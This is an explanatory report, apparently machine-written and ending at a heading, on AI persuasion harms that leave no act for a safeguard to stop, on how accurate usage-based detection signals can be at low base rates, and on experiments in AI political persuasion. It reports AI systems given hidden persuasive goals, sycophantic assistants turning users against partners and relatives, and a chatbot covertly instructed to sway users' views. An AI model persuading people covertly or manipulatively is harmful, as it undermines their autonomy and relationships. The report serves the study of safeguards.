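# Persuasion harms without a triggering action, and whether content-blind signals can detect them

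## Which persuasion harms involve no action that a safeguard could stop?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Conversational AI systems can now do it well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals, such as winning people over to a policy or an investment fund. On policy and finance, people who chatted with the model changed their views more often than people who read a set of one-sided cards.

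Much persuasion is harmless or useful. Some safeguards against harmful persuasion step in when a person is about to do something irreversible, such as sending money or giving away a password. But a person can adopt extremist beliefs, change their vote, begin to think about self-harm or stop trusting their family without ever taking an action that a safeguard could stop. It is much less clear whether these harms leave other traces, such as long hours of use or a sudden change of habit, that could be detected without reading the conversation.

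In this report, the persuader is the AI system or person trying to change what the user believes, wants or feels. The guardian is the program, service or institution protecting the user, such as a bank, a parental-control app or a second AI model. The guardian may be less capable than the persuader. For example, a model small enough to run on a phone may have to protect someone talking to one of the strongest models on the market.

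The guardian could read the conversation and judge whether the arguments are honest, but the arguments can then persuade the guardian too. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had language models try to persuade one another and found that weaker models were easier to persuade than stronger ones, and that models in general were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap among models judging legal arguments, with larger models far harder to persuade one to one. Some of the smallest models seemed surprisingly steady when weighing competing arguments, but probably because they could hardly tell the arguments apart and decided closer to random. An onlooker may be harder to persuade than a participant. Still, whether a relative means well is a highly subjective question, so a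 weak guardian has good reason to prefer a rule that works whatever the persuader says.

### How a bank holds a payment

A structural trigger is a rule that starts a safeguard when a defined event occurs, whatever arguments led to it. This event, called the triggering action, is an observable act at which the safeguard can intervene, such as making a payment or disclosing a password.

Since 30 October 2024, for example, new regulations have let British banks slow down payments that a fraudster has talked a customer into making. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the procedure. Suppose that over six weeks an online acquaintance, either a person or an AI system, has convinced Anna to send £9,000 to an account she has never paid before.

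1. On Monday Anna enters the payment order. This is the triggering action. Until now the bank has known nothing of the acquaintance.
2. The bank's software flags the payment because it does not fit her history. That alone proves little. People with steady habits make odd payments now and then, and the regulator treats an unusual payment as "only a basis for further enquiry".
3. By the end of Tuesday the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than Anna. The grounds need an objective factual basis, more than speculation but less than knowledge. If the bank has none by then, it loses the power to delay.
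4. If it has them, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order. The money stays in Anna's account, where she cannot spend it. The bank must tell her about the delay and the reason by Tuesday night.
5. Staff use the time to contact Anna, the receiving bank or the police.
6. The bank then pays as soon as it has established that it should, or refuses.

Only the first step of this procedure ignores what the acquaintance said, because the staff who ring Anna will certainly ask her about it. By then, though, the money is safe for some days. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes the extra 72 hours as time to "break the spell" of the fraudster. This does not always work. Respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may take a refused payment to another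 bank, and the regulator confirmed that a bank may try to talk the customer out of switching banks too.

The arrangement depends on three facts about payments. The order passes through the bank's own systems before any money leaves, a delay inconveniences an honest customer only slightly, and the bank can check the receiving account without having to assess Anna's state of mind.

### The same six weeks without a payment

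Suppose the same acquaintance instead spends the six weeks trying to convince Anna that her sister Ruth cannot be trusted. In the first week he asks about her family, and Anna mentions that Ruth forgot her birthday. In the second he asks whether Ruth often forgets her. By the third, Anna is looking for examples herself and finds four. In the fourth he wonders why Ruth was so keen to help with their mother's paperwork. In the fifth Anna ignores two of Ruth's calls, and in the sixth she believes that Ruth is after their mother's house.

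No step here gives a guardian a chance to intervene. The early weeks contain only talk about family. The only outward sign is the unanswered calls, and people leave calls unanswered every day. Even if a guardian noticed them, it would have nothing to delay, because a belief can't be put on hold while staff make enquiries. Anna will not complain, since as far as she knows she has learned something about her sister. If she later cuts Ruth out of her will, a lawyer could insist on a waiting period, but by then she will already have stopped trusting Ruth. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) warns that long interactions allow persuasion "in small and sometimes unnoticeable increments".

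The story is invented, but parts of it closely resemble real cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. The most common subject of conversations that risked distorting the user's picture of reality was what another person thinks or feels. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, the assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users decided to end relationships based on these judgments. Severe cases of reality distortion were rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion. The assistant usually agreed with users who came looking for a verdict, rather than following a plan to persuade them.

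PolitiFact reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who later died by suicide, told ChatGPT that his brother was friends only with what Adam showed him. According to court records, the chatbot replied that the brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that it had seen everything.

### Degrees of content-blindness

Without an act to wait for, a guardian needs some other signal, and signals differ in how much of the conversation they use.

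| What the guardian uses | What it might show in Anna's case | Content-blind? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and volume | Two hours of messages every night, fewer calls to Ruth | Yes |
| The user's own answers to questions | Anna's trust in Ruth falls from 8 out of 10 to 3 | Yes, with a reservation |
| Topic | Most of the conversation concerns family | No |
| The argument itself | The claim that Ruth wants the house | No |

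Belief checks, which are repeated questions to the user about beliefs, intentions or mood, count as content-blind with one reservation. A guardian that relies on them never reads what the persuader wrote, so the argument cannot sway it directly. But it does learn about the user's state of mind, and a persuader that knows about the questions can coach the answers. Evidence from belief checks therefore needs separate treatment from evidence about hours and message counts. Topic is not content-blind, because a program has to read the words to assign one.

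Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, draws the line elsewhere, calling a technique "content-oblivious" if it works without the provider being able to open users' messages at will. A user's report of an abusive message qualifies under that definition, although a moderator then reads the message. Pfefferkorn also warns that content and metadata (information about a message or a user) are not stable categories. For example, a picture is content when someone sends it in a message but metadata when they use it as their avatar. Anna's call records raise the same difficulty, because a count of calls shows only volume, but knowing that the phone number belongs to her sister reveals something about her life.

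Pfefferkorn's survey gives a rough idea of how services used such signals in 2021. Of 13 respondents, answering for services that ranged from a site with 2,000 users to WhatsApp, nine used metadata against abuse. All nine used it against spam and bots, five against terrorism, five against misinformation and one against self-harm. Across the whole sample, metadata did not rank as the most useful method for any of twelve kinds of abuse. For terrorism, misinformation and self-harm, the respondents preferred user reports. The sample is small and the survey does not cover AI persuaders, but relying on user reports is a problem here because somebody must recognize the harm to report it, and Anna does not.

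### The four harms

Laboratory experiments suggest that people's actions are a poor measure of how much their beliefs have changed, though these were single sessions with a few pounds at stake. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, participants chose between two fictitious food supplements. A model instructed to manipulate them reversed their preference more often than the cards did, yet the groups did not differ detectably in whether people then gave up bonus money for a trial or asked to see an adviser. In the experiments on health and policy, participants in India were more willing to take the follow-up actions than those elsewhere, although their beliefs had strengthened less.

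Radicalization is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs and, in some cases, to accept violence in support of them. It changes who a person sees as the enemy and what they think one may do to them. El-Sayed and colleagues list it, along with social alienation, among the possible results of prolonged engagement with an AI companion. Observable acts may follow, such as joining a group, buying a weapon or attacking someone, but many people who adopt such beliefs never do any of these things. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum post, separates beliefs that drive action from beliefs that people profess mainly to show which group they belong to, and an outsider will often struggle to tell which kind a person holds. Family and friends are the most likely to notice a change, while the police usually have grounds to look only once a crime is near.

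A changed vote does involve an act, and it falls on a known date. Before then, the persuasion changes which candidate the voter prefers, or whether they want to vote at all. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that persuades a user to vote for a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values. Pollsters can measure a shift across a population, and some countries publish who voted, but the ballot is secret, so no record shows how a given person voted. Knowing would not help a guardian either, because holding back a ballot for four days to make enquiries would be a worse wrong than most of the persuasion it might catch.

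Self-harm ideation means thoughts of hurting or killing oneself. The harm is a change in mood and in what the person contemplates, and it may never lead to an attempt. An attempt is observable, but a safeguard triggered by one comes too late. Before an attempt, only the person and anyone they confide in know about the thoughts. If they confide in a chatbot, its operator holds the messages and may be the only other party that could find out.

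Losing trust in other people changes how someone interprets their motives. This can end in a visible break, but much of the harm consists of things that don't happen, such as an apology, and an observer would have to notice their absence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants considered a conflict with another person with the help of either a flattering model or a more balanced one. The flattering model left them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when the chat was hypothetical and by 10% when it was live, and they trusted that model more. The other person in such a conflict may feel the distance without knowing why. Lost trust also makes other persuasion harms harder to detect, because the relatives and friends whom the user now avoids are the people most likely to notice radicalization or despair.

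All four are probably uncommon among users at any given time, so a signal would have to be very accurate before anyone could act on it.

### When a changed mind counts as harm

El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. They concede that real conversations mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames the client about their body.

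El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process. Manipulation does process harm even if it fails, because it bypasses or overrides the person's own reasoning. Outcome harm can follow from either manipulation or honest persuasion. An AI system might use honest arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. Outcome harm also depends heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. Partly for that reason, El-Sayed and colleagues recommend concentrating on the process.

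A content-blind guardian cannot follow that recommendation, since it never sees the process. A payment hold doesn't need to see it, because it guards against a loss of money that happens through a single act. Anna's second story has no such outcome to guard against. Even checking the content for manipulation would help less than one might hope. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative techniques, these appeared in 30.3% of its responses on policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, yet the two versions changed participants' beliefs about equally often. Maligning other people was associated with more belief change, which is a bad sign for Ruth, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less.

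Beliefs are also harder to guard than payments because a change of belief is not harmful in itself. Ruth may really be after the house, in which case the acquaintance has helped Anna, and a guardian that defended her old opinion would have kept her in error. Elections are meant to let voters switch parties after hearing a good argument. A bank doesn't have to judge any of this and can just check who controls the receiving account. A guardian of beliefs would have to know whether the new belief is true, how the person came to it and whether it fits what they care about. Self-harm ideation is the exception, since hardly anyone would consider it an improvement, whatever led to it.

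Full access to the conversation does not settle these questions either. Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for harm, because a person's own values seldom show in a transcript. To count a harm as having happened, they looked for markers such as regret or an action based on a false premise. By these markers, they found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Most of the people with distorted beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, such as adopting the assistant's moral verdict on a partner. They warn against taking this as reassuring, because a person can absorb someone else's judgment without noticing and so has no reason to mention it later.

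## How accurate must a signal be when the harm is rare?

When there is no payment to trigger a check, a guardian must judge which users may be coming to harm, and it will misjudge some of them. How often it does so depends on the signal, but even more on how rare the harm is. If only one or two people in a thousand suffer the harm, a seemingly accurate signal can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

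The base rate is the share of people affected by the harm. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the signal flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it can be calculated from the other three.

### A worked example with a million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, a service with one million users has 1,500 who are at risk and 998,500 who are not. Suppose the guardian's signal is a rule about late-night use, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

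1. The signal flags 80% of the 1,500 people at risk, which makes 1,200 true flags.
2. It also flags 5% of the other 998,500, which makes 49,925 false ones.
3. Of 51,125 flags in all, 1,200 are right. The positive predictive value is 2.3%.

With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

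Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more than improving sensitivity. If the signal caught all 1,500 cases, the share of its flags that are right would rise only to 2.9%, because it would still wrongly flag 49,925 people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, and 55% of its flags would be right.

There are about 670 harmless cases for every harmful one. Half of all flags will be right only if a flag is about 670 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one. In the first version of the example it is 16 times as likely (80% against 5%), and in the second it is 800 times as likely. It is hard to think of any habit, including late-night use, that is 670 times as common among people planning suicide as among everyone else.

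Repeated checks increase the number of harmless users who are flagged. If the guardian checks every week, and each harmless user has an independent 5% chance of a false flag each time, 93% of them will be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the same people would be flagged again and again, so fewer would be affected, but they would be under almost constant suspicion.

### Where the base rates come from

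In addition to its estimate for suicidal planning, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, since small differences in method have a large effect on counts of rare events. It illustrates the base-rate problem by comparing its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

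Sharma and colleagues reported figures of a similar size in a January 2026 study of Claude conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for reality distortion in the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". A severe rating meant, for example, that the assistant had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Opus checked for actual distortion only in conversations it had rated moderate or severe.

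The table applies the two versions of the signal, both with 80% sensitivity, to these base rates.

| Harm counted | Base rate | How many times likelier a flag must be for half of flags to be right | Value at a 5% false-positive rate | Value at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, per weekly user (OpenAI) | 0.15% | 670 | 2.3% | 55% |
| Severe potential for reality distortion, per conversation (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | 1,300 | 1.2% | 38% |
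| Possible signs of psychosis or mania, per weekly user (OpenAI) | 0.07% | 1,400 | 1.1% | 36% |
| Actual reality distortion, per conversation (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% | 2,100 | 0.8% | 28% |

The two companies count different things. A heavy user has many conversations in a week, so a share of conversations does not translate into a share of people. Neither company's figures give a base rate for radicalization, changed votes or lost trust in relatives.

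The estimates also depend on classifiers that make mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If it flags 1,500 users in a million, most of those flags are false, and only about 630 of the million users are really at risk. The base rate is then 0.06%, not 0.15%. OpenAI gives no error rates for its count. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard for counting severe cases, because a "moderate" rating would count as agreeing with "severe". But their screening also lost about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, and they consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound. The true rates could plausibly be a few times higher or lower. At three times the base rate, more than nine in ten of the weaker signal's flags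 in the worked example would still be false.

A guardian can do much better by looking only at people for whom the base rate is high. Sharma and colleagues found a base rate of 8% for conversations on relationships and lifestyle. At that rate, 58% of the flags from the signal with a 5% false-positive rate would be correct. But a content-blind guardian can't pick out these conversations, because it doesn't know what they are about. It could use other facts if it has them, such as the user's age or a request from a worried doctor.

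According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI found that less than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Suppose a guardian used such long sessions as a signal and flagged 2% of a million teenagers, or 20,000 people. If 0.15% of teenagers are at risk, as in the estimate for users in general, that is 1,500 people. Even if all of them were flagged, only 7.5% of the flags would be right. For any signal, the share of correct flags can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of people flagged. A more realistic overlap would give a much lower figure.

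### What a flag justifies

A signal that is usually wrong can still be worth using if the response to it is mild. The guardian should respond when the expected benefit to true cases exceeds the expected cost to false ones. If p is the positive predictive value, B the average benefit of responding to a true case and C the average cost of responding to a false one, the rule is:

respond if p × B > (1 − p) × C

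In the worked example with a 5% false-positive rate, there are about 42 false flags for every true one. A response is therefore worth making only if the good it does in a true case is at least 42 times the harm it does in a false one.

A signal can be accurate enough to justify asking a user a question but not locking their account, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a gentle question ("You've been up late a lot this week. How are you doing?") causes one unit of harm, as annoyance, to a user who is not at risk, and brings a user at risk 100 units of benefit on average, counting the many who brush it off. The 1,200 true flags then bring 120,000 units of benefit and the 49,925 false ones cause 49,925 units of harm, so the guardian should ask. Locking the account might bring 500 units of benefit in a true case but cause 50 units of harm in a false one, because people lose access to their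 work or to a source of comfort. The benefit is then 600,000 units and the harm about 2.5 million, so the guardian should not lock accounts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the harm from false locks falls to about 50,000 units and locking becomes worthwhile. On these assumptions, the question needs a positive predictive value of about 1%, and the lock needs about 9%.

B and C are hard to estimate. B must be net of any harm the response does to true cases. For example, someone in despair may take a lockout as another rejection. C can go well beyond annoyance, as when a program tells a parent that their child may hold extremist views. False flags also make the response less effective, since a user who has dismissed the same question thirty times will probably dismiss it again without reading it.

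Break reminders are among the least disruptive interventions, so they need to help only a few people to be worthwhile. According to Geo News, OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, and the article mentions no comparison group.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that responds more strongly as the evidence gets stronger. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who has a week to accept the role. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do in under an hour. The contact receives a message only if the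 reviewers also see a serious concern. The message is short and gives the general reason but no part of the chat.

A second stage of this kind works because it starts from a much higher base rate than the first. Suppose reviewers examine the 51,125 flags from the worked example, confirm 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. They pass on 1,080 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so just over half of the cases they pass on are true, a far higher share than either stage would achieve alone.

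However, the reviewers would have a great deal to read. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. At that scale, a signal as loose as the one in the example would produce about 41 million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 85,000 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to examine. OpenAI's system also reads the conversation from the first stage, whereas a guardian that stays content-blind throughout has no transcript to give a reviewer. Its second stage can only be something like asking the user.

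### How much any analysis can extract from a signal

A better program could get more out of the same hours and message counts, but only up to a limit that depends on how differently the signal is distributed in harmful and harmless cases. The total variation distance measures this difference. Any set of values the signal can have, such as "more than three hours a day", has a probability in each group, and the total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities that any such set produces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

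Any rule for flagging people amounts to choosing a set of values. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of that set in harmful cases, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set in harmless cases. The gap between the two cannot be larger than the largest gap available. Therefore:

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Recent papers apply that standard bound to quite different problems. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), for instance, applies it to programs that monitor AI agents for failures, and notes that the bound covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. A guardian can raise the limit by collecting new kinds of data, but not by analysing the old data more thoroughly.

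Here is an invented example with a distance of 0.1.

| Daily use | Harmless cases | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 18% | 21% |
| Over 3 hours | 2% | 9% |

Sessions longer than three hours are more than four times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones, but a rule that flags them catches only 9% of harmful cases. Lowering the cutoff to one hour catches 30% of harmful cases but also flags 20% of harmless ones. That difference of ten percentage points is the largest that any cutoff gives.

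If the guardian can have a false-positive rate of 1% and the distance is 0.1, its sensitivity cannot exceed 11%. Among the million users, it catches at most 165 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses at least 1,335, while wrongly flagging 9,985 others. At best, 1.6% of its flags are right. The limit still allows a signal that is right half the time, but that signal could flag only about 300 people, half of them correctly, and would miss about 1,350 of the people at risk.

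*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) cites an equivalent form of this limit in work on detecting AI-generated images. In this form, the share of missed cases plus the false-positive rate is at least 1 minus the distance. For a distance of 0.1, the two add up to at least 90%. A guardian would need a distance of about 0.8 to match the better signal in the worked example, which has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

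A persuader whose conversations look ordinary shrinks the distance. If harmful conversations had exactly the same lengths, times and message counts as harmless ones, the distance would be zero, and a flag would be no more likely in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. Harmful conversations can look ordinary without anyone intending it. For example, an assistant may agree too readily with a user about a relative during a ten-minute chat at lunchtime. Persuasion that remains this unobtrusive may also be weaker, which would limit the damage.

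#### More observations of the same person

The distance can grow if the guardian observes each person many times. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes this point about telling machine-written text from human text. If one observation gives a distance of d, n independent observations give a combined distance of at least 1 − 2 × exp(−n × d² / 2), where exp is the exponential function. For d = 0.1, about 460 observations guarantee a distance of 0.8. At one observation a day, that takes about 15 months.

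Anna's acquaintance needed six weeks, so a guardian in the invented example could count the days in a six-week period when a person exceeds one hour, and flag anyone with 15 or more. If the days are independent, this rule flags 26% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones. It flags far more harmful cases than any single-day rule with a similar false-positive rate, but only about 3% of its flags among the million users would be correct.

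In practice, a person's usage on different days is not independent. Someone who works night shifts and likes to talk to a chatbot afterwards will exceed the limit week after week. More data then give the guardian stronger evidence that this person is a heavy user, but no more evidence that anything is wrong. Comparing people with their own past habits may reduce this problem, but habits also change when people switch jobs, fall ill or have a baby.

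Harmless users also differ from one another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written essays, points out that earlier results assumed one known distribution for human writing and one for AI writing. If harmless users are a mixture of groups, an average false-positive rate can hide large differences between those groups. A usage signal with a 1% false-positive rate overall might flag 20% of night-shift workers. If they make up 2% of users, they would account for about 40% of the false flags.

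How accurate a signal can be within this limit has to be measured. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* counters pessimism about detecting generated images with the hypothesis that real and generated images always differ enough to tell apart. There is no comparable reason to expect a large difference in usage data. Someone being misled by a persuader and someone enjoying a good conversation may well be active at the same hours.

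### Why fraud detection has it easier

Fraud is rare among payments too, but banks can find out how well their signals work. If Anna sends £9,000 to a fraudster, she will probably notice the loss eventually and dispute the payment. The bank then has a confirmed case with an amount, a date and a receiving account. It can check whether its software flagged the payment, count the frauds it missed and the honest payments it held up, and adjust the software. Some victims never report the fraud, out of shame or because they still trust the fraudster, and some disputes are mistaken, but the bank still has a large and growing collection of cases with known outcomes.

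If Anna loses trust in Ruth, by contrast, she disputes nothing, and the harm has no specific date. Whether or not a guardian flags her in the fourth week, nothing later shows whether it was right. Without confirmed cases, it can neither train a detector properly nor measure the detector's sensitivity. It also cannot calculate a positive predictive value, because the base rate is unknown too.

User feedback does not fill the gap. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with signs of an adopted false belief received more approval than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values received less, often because the users regretted what they had done. A detector trained on complaints would therefore learn to detect people who had already noticed the problem, and would probably miss people like Anna. Sharma and colleagues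 also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user over six weeks.

Experts could examine a random sample of users instead, but this is expensive when the harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.15%, a sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 true cases. If the signal catches 12 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. The experts would also disagree. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, even though they could read the text. Experts would surely find it no easier to judge whether a user's new opinion of her sister is a harm.

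Testers can also stage the cases. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen teenage accounts and used them for conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to Geo News, the group found that ChatGPT often alerted the linked parent accounts late or not at all. OpenAI objected that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered alerts. Such a test can reveal missed cases, because the testers know what each account is meant to represent, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary teenagers would trigger false alarms.

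Staging works even less well for a content-blind signal. A tester can type what a desperate teenager might write, but can't imitate such a teenager's hours and habits without already knowing the patterns the guardian is trying to find.

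## Does time spent with a persuader predict changed opinions and votes?

Of the four harms, a changed political opinion is the easiest to study, because researchers can create confirmed cases. They randomly assign people to talk to a persuader or not, ask for their opinions before and after, and compare the groups. Across these experiments, exposure time, or how long a person has spent with a persuader, is a poor predictor of opinion change. Conversations of under ten minutes have shifted opinions by several points out of 100, while eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot hardly shifted them.

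### A few minutes can change an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues, then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them to adopt a particular position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. On average, they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

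Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Chatting with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used a similar design for elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chat lasted about six minutes according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and about eight according to the researchers' supplement. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

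Press accounts disagree about whether Trump or Harris supporters moved more. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. Science News reports the reverse. The supplement fits the Smithsonian version better, since the gap between the two chatbots' effects was slightly larger among people who had leaned towards Trump.

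Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, and repeated the experiment before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's.

| Election | Difference in stated votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
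| Canada, 2025 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
| Poland, 2025, runoff | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

Each of these differences combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so a single conversation has a smaller effect than the table might suggest. In the United States, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a chat with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a chat with the pro-Trump one. A persuader can also help a candidate without changing anyone's preference, by affecting whether people intend to vote. Supporters of either candidate rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher on a 100-point scale if they had talked to their own candidate's chatbot rather than the other one.

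The subject of a conversation can matter far more than its length. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for "yes" ended up 23 points apart from those who heard the case for "no", about eight times the gap in the presidential experiment. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

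### How much of the change lasts

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted for more than a month, but their evidence is weaker. They got that figure from how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at follow-up. When they compared the two groups again, about a quarter of the original gap was left, which was too little to distinguish from zero. They could still detect an effect on stated votes for Harris, but not on those for Trump.

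*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In its experiments, AI models were more persuasive than lay people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the models had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than the fundraisers had. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not planned these follow-ups in advance.

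The date of a conversation probably affects votes more than its length does. A short chat in the last week of a campaign will still have much of its effect on polling day, whereas a longer one in the spring may have lost most of its effect by November. A running total of hours doesn't include this difference in timing.

### Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its operator has secretly told it to influence their views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen.

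1. In the summer of 2026 they invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot service they had built, with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude. For four weeks participants got used to it by doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip.
2. They then divided 3,160 active users at random into a covert group (1,422 people), an overt group (632) and a control group (1,106).
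3. For the next eight weeks, participants earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. In the covert group, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing position on basic income. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other groups had the ordinary chatbot.
4. At the end, everyone answered three questions about basic income. The overt group then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

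The covert group had 92,308 sessions, about 65 per person, and the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, just a third of the group had come across the subject. The researchers therefore added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income.

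The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share supporting a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
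| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect on the three questions together was barely statistically significant. The one-percentage-point change on the monthly payment was not significant, as the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

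### Why so many conversations did so little

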